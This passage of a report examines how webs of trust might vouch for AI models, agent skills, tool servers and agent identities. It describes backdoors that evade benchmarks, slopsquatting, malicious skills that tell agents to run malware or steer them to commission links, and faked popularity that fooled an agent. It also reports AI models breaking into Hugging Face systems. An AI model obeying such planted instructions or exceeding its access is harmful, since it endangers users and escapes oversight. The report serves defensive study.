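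P is also selling the model, so it has a reason to recommend lenient evaluators. A2 may have vouched only for P's honesty or the security of its releases, not for its ability to judge evaluators. A careful buyer should treat these as separate questions, as PGP would. If A2 examined E2 and vouched for it directly, the buyer would have two independent paths even without relying on P.

Independent paths don't guarantee independent tests, though. Suppose all three evaluators use the same benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and it can't trigger the backdoor in 200 of every 1,000 backdoored models. Each evaluator also misses 10% of the other 800 through its own mistakes. One evaluator would then miss 280 of the 1,000 models. All three would miss about 201, the 200 that the benchmark can't catch and about one that they all happened to overlook. If their errors were independent, all three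 would miss only about 22.

The choice of benchmark matters more here than the number of evaluators, and ordinary benchmarks are poor at revealing backdoors. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, a backdoor changed a model's average score on four common benchmarks by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one of the four, which measures truthfulness, changed by up to 10%, but the researchers could detect this only because they had trained a matching clean model, which an evaluator usually doesn't have. So the buyer should ask which tests each evaluator ran, as well as who vouches for that evaluator.

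The buyer, auditors, evaluators and numbers in this example are invented, and no public network of this kind appears to exist for AI models. Some of the pieces already exist. Hugging Face shows scan results from outside security companies, developers can sign models, and evaluators can sign their results with the same tools. Proofs of honest training are still proposals, and proofs of authorship built into a model's weights exist only for the restricted neural networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied.

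### A few evaluators or a network?

Most buyers would find it easier to rely on a few well-known evaluators than to trace paths of trust through a network. Large evaluators can also afford experiments that volunteers would struggle to pay for. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained 72 models to study poisoning, and their team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. A law could also give a public body access to training data that a company would never show to strangers. If the evaluator made a serious mistake, people would know whom to hold responsible.

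A central organisation can also correct its mistakes for everyone at once. When Google started checking for abandoned model names, all Vertex AI customers benefited without having to do anything.

But before the correction, Google's mistake had put all of those customers at risk too. Central services are also attractive targets. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If everyone relies on one evaluator's tests, an attacker only needs a backdoor that passes those tests. Buyers may also doubt a foreign government's evaluator, especially since a state was probably behind the XZ backdoor.

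A decentralized network could provide more variety, with evaluators using different methods and buyers choosing whom to believe. It would be most useful for small fine-tuned models that no public body will ever examine. However, it would have the same trouble as the PGP web of trust in getting people to do the checks, and testing a model properly takes far more effort than checking a passport. It would also provide little variety if its members all used the same free benchmark.

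Hubs could easily scan every model centrally and leave slower tests to a few accountable evaluators. Ali and Case estimate that one copy of ModelShield can check about 4,856 models a day, so 14 copies could scan a hub of two million models in about a month. Thorough tests for hidden behaviour take much longer, but most models descend from a fairly small number of base models. The evaluators, preferably in different countries and using different tests, could concentrate on those base models.

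People who know the developers of smaller models could then vouch for who made each one and which base model it came from. If an evaluator later found a backdoor in a base model, those records would help users find the models built on it and stop using them until someone had tested them. The evaluators would still need to test some of the most popular fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can make a model dangerous even if its base model passed every test.

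## Can a web of trust vouch for AI agents and the tools they install?

An AI agent combines a model with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or spending money. Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to make her program send calendar invitations. The agent may choose and install a package, download instructions for using a calendar service, and connect to a server that can read her calendar. Ana may see only the finished feature. A developer who types `npm install` has at least chosen the main package, if not its dependencies, but when an agent chooses, possibly no one has looked at even the main package.

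### Packages that don't exist

Attackers can register the package names that language models sometimes invent, which is known as slopsquatting.

In a 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They gave programming questions to 16 models released by mid-2024 and checked the packages named in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

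*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same questions. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. The one model with downloadable weights did about as well as the others. The best model was no better than the best one from 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered a package under one of these names could reach customers of several AI companies.

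Stronger models have come out since, and Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. An agent that checks the registry will notice that a package is missing, but the check no longer helps once someone has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested smaller models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged belonged to real PyPI packages, which were poor lookalikes of well-known projects.

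Attackers do not seem to have made much use of the package names that models invent. Churilov tracked 2,282 of these names for about six months, and people registered 25. One carried malware, which npm removed, but nobody has shown that the attacker got the name from a model. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

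Vouching would work well against slopsquatting, because an invented package name has no vouches even after an attacker registers it. If Ana's agent could install only packages that someone she trusts had reviewed, it would refuse the fake one, but it would also refuse most legitimate packages because few have reviews.

### Skills

A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, called SKILL.md, and often some scripts. An agent reads the instructions and normally runs the scripts with the user's access to files and accounts. Attackers can put malicious code in the scripts or malicious requests in the instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator skill whose script gave an attacker control of the computer. Other skills tell the agent that it must first run a command, which downloads malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026)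 points out that an attacker can pass off such steps as part of the user's task, so stealing a password looks like setting up a login.

Several groups have searched skill marketplaces for malware. The best known of these is ClawHub, which serves the agent software OpenClaw. The company Koi Security reviewed every skill there in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. OpenClaw's developers later published their own results. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered three other marketplaces or directories and counted skills that hid a malicious purpose behind a useful one.

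| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious skills found |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| OpenClaw | 67,453 | 206 (0.31%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 (0.06%) |

Liu and colleagues used the most careful method. They first searched for skills with suspicious patterns and found 4,287. They ran each of these in isolation with fake passwords for it to steal, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed those 762 by hand. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills that the team reported. The method could still miss malware that matched none of the patterns.

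The percentages vary so much partly because a few attackers uploaded many copies. One campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, and one attacker accounted for 54.1% of those Liu and colleagues confirmed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also reports attackers republishing the same skill under new author names. The share of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on whether a marketplace has just had a large campaign and how quickly it removed the malicious skills.

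Much higher figures usually count something other than malware. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit in which 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability, but many of these could be honest mistakes. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that marketplaces' own scans marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious but only 6% on SkillsDirectory. The scanners' settings may explain much of that gap.

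### Popular by forgery

Users often choose skills by their download counts. Early in 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a harmless imitation of a backdoor for OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* describes how he pushed the skill's count past 4,000 by repeatedly requesting the same download address. Developers in seven countries then installed it.

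OpenClaw took O'Reilly on as its lead security adviser, but in March researchers at the security company Silverfort found another way to inflate download counts. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a test skill that appeared to manage Outlook email and calendars but also sent the researchers each user's name and network domain. They faked enough downloads to put it first in its category. Over the next six days, agents ran it about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. There may have been fewer victims than runs, since one agent could run the skill many times.

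The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose theirs, explaining that the skill had the highest score. ClawHub calculated that score partly from downloads, so the agent was relying on the same faked download count as the human users. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report.

### What the marketplaces now check

In February 2026, OpenClaw began sending every new ClawHub skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that also has an AI model review the files. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and rescans every skill daily. Since June, an AI agent has weighed the results from VirusTotal and two other scanners along with each skill's origin and history. Each skill also has a Skill Card, which lists its publisher, abilities and scan results.

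The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. According to OpenClaw, all three flagged only 468 of the 67,453. Of the 206 skills that the AI agent judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 14. OpenClaw says this is because the scanners look for different things, which is a good reason to use several. But the AI agent also rated 25,504 skills, about 38% of the total, as suspicious. Users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of skills.

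Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another, money-radar, gave financial advice. Each time it ran, it fetched a product list from its publisher's website and instructed the agent to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill, so a vouch tied to the skill's hash would not have covered them.

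Users could share reviews of skills, as Rust developers share reviews of packages with cargo-vet. SKILL.md files are often short, so reading them might take less work than reading a package. But O'Reilly argues that reading a skill no longer reveals what it will do, because that depends on how the model interprets the instructions. A useful review would therefore have to name the model and agent software used to test the skill, and its result might not hold for other models or software.

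### Tool servers

Agents also reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server provides tools to an agent, such as one that searches a database. The server may run on the user's computer or on someone else's.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned source code for 14,353 of them. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1%, an estimate Kraishan lowered to about 7.6% after checking a sample of the findings by hand. Most of the affected servers accepted connections without proper authentication. The scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, although it could have missed disguised ones. Careless settings are therefore a more common problem in this registry than obvious attacks.

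Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 running servers in July and found 68 vulnerabilities. About 92% of the servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access, and 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

GitHub stars were a poor guide to safety here too. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of weaknesses, but among servers of similar size and age, those with more stars had somewhat fewer weaknesses.

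Servers also change after people have approved them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changes to their description, packages or address. In many cases only the description changed, but 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves. However, the protocol does not notify users of the change, so they can't tell a routine move from a takeover.

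If Ana runs a server on her own computer, someone can vouch for its exact files. The operator of a remote server can replace the program without changing anything Ana can check, so vouching for the server means vouching for its operator. Kraishan suggests that agent software remember a server's address and package hashes and warn the user if they change. Many PGP users settled for this approach, called trust on first use. It would detect a move to a new host, but not new code at the same address.

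### What is an agent's identity?

Other people may also have to decide whether to trust Ana's agent, for instance when it submits code to their project or offers to do paid work. Kalu and colleagues would let ARMS rate a person, an agent, or the two together, but say that agents first need stable identities. At least four parts of an agent affect how it behaves.

| Part | How a change could matter |
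|---|---|
| Model family | A model from another developer may make different mistakes |
| Model version | An update may fix old faults and introduce new ones |
| Surrounding software | New instructions, tools or skills may give the agent more power or mislead it |
| Operator | A new owner may use the same agent for fraud |

Suppose the agent has completed 200 similar jobs without a failure. If nothing about it has changed, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1.5% of such jobs. Ana then switches the agent to a new model, and it completes ten more jobs successfully. From those ten alone, we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 26%. The older jobs are still some evidence, but nobody knows how much. Even the 1.5% figure doesn't measure the risk from a backdoor that none of the 200 jobs triggered.

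An operator may not know that the model has changed. Churilov requested a DeepSeek model through a name that was supposed to refer to version V3.2, but the model name in the service's replies during the same period was that of a V4 model.

A web of trust would work better if it kept one record for the operator and another for each version of the agent. A buyer could then see both that the operator has been reliable for years and that the current version is a week old. With a single record, erasing it at every update would mean few agents kept one for long, while never erasing it would let an operator earn a good reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one.

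Operators can also discard agents that do badly. Suppose an operator's agents fail one job in five. If the operator starts 100 of them under separate names, about 33 will complete their first five jobs without failing. The operator can delete the other 67 and advertise the 33 perfect records. Linking every agent to its operator would expose this, as long as the operator could not easily get a new name too.

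### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) links an agent to a web domain. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) first proposed it, and the Linux Foundation accepted the project on 10 November 2026. Eleven organisations support it, and an agent directory from another Linux Foundation project can already verify ANS identities.

An ANS name contains a version number and a domain, as in It's FOSS's example, `ans://v1.0.0.my-agent.example.com`. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent gets such a name. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, much as a certificate authority does for a website. It then issues one certificate for the domain and another for that version of the agent, and records the registration in a log that it can only add to. If someone stole the key that signs the log, users could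 no longer trust any record in it.

GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes a system in which an agent's host has to register a new version when the agent's code changes. The system then revokes the old certificate after a grace period of 24 to 72 hours. This handles changes to an agent's code better than a permanent name would. But the host has to start the new registration, so an operator who quietly switched models could probably keep using the old certificate.

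ANS doesn't assess how an agent behaves. *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026) gives the example of a payment agent that has verified an invoicing agent's identity, domain and certificate, but still has to decide whether to trust it with $50,000. The specification leaves that decision to a separate index that would draw on the log and other sources. A fraudster can register a domain, get a valid ANS name for it, and buy another domain after being caught.

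### ERC-8004 and bought reputations

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party runs. One registry holds agents' identities and another holds feedback about them. The standard also describes a third registry for recording independent checks of agents' work. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operator can rate it.

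In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the first two registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found no working version of the third registry.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
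| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without evidence of any interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This method could also flag honest people who used the same funding service, so the true share of fake reviewers may be lower. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated.

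The standard's built-in summary is an average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

If an agent has 50 ratings that average 95, a single rating of −3,730 would reduce its average to 20 (51 × 20 − 50 × 95 = −3,730). Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but many agents have so few ratings that an attacker could still shift their averages with a handful of fake ones. Among agents with ratings on a 100-point scale, one extra perfect score was typically enough to reach an average of 90. Posting a rating on Base cost about a quarter of a cent.

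The standard's designers anticipated fake reviewers, so they warn against averaging everyone's feedback and let users choose whose ratings to count. The chosen reviewers act as the seed that any Sybil-resistant metric needs. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems meant to help users choose reviewers did not yet exist, so only a buyer who already knows some reliable reviewers could use the registry safely.

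Xiong and colleagues recommend that every review refer to an interaction that others can verify, such as a payment to the agent or an attested task. This would make fake reviews more expensive, though an operator could pay its own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fees. ERC-8004 also lets owners transfer agents, so someone could buy one with a good record and use it for something else.

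### Vouching or limiting access

*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score puts no limit on how much a buyer can lose by trusting it. Its design limits how much credit honest agents extend to a part of the network, however many fake identities that part contains. Users can also limit agents in simpler ways, such as giving an agent its own account with little money in it, running skills without access to personal files, or blocking connections to unknown websites.

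Suppose Ana's agent installs 50 skills a year, and one skill in 500 steals everything the agent can reach. The agent then has about a 9.5% chance of installing at least one malicious skill in a year. If it can reach $10,000, Ana's expected loss is about $950. Reviews that catch nine out of ten malicious skills would reduce that loss to about $100. Without reviews, but with the agent limited to $200, her expected loss would be about $19.

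Limits are usually the better protection when a tool doesn't need much access. A calculator can work without the internet, and blocking its connections protects Ana whether its author is malicious, careless or the victim of a stolen account. She also doesn't need to find someone who has reviewed it. But the software has to enforce the limit, and on OpenClaw, according to Unit 42, an installed skill gets all of the agent's authority. Asking the user to approve each action is a weak substitute. O'Reilly told The Stack that people stop reading after about ten requests.

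Vouching matters more when the job requires dangerous access. An agent that pays a company's suppliers must be able to move large sums, and an email assistant has to read private messages. Limits also do little against bad advice. Money-radar could have run in complete isolation, with a fixed list of products, and still sent users to whichever bank paid its publisher most. Isolating a coding agent protects Ana's computer while the agent works, but it doesn't protect the people who later run the code.

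A list of approved packages, skills and servers combines the two approaches. The agent can install anything on the list without asking, and a person decides what to add, perhaps relying on reviews from people they trust. The agent should not be able to edit the list, because a malicious skill could contain instructions to add another.
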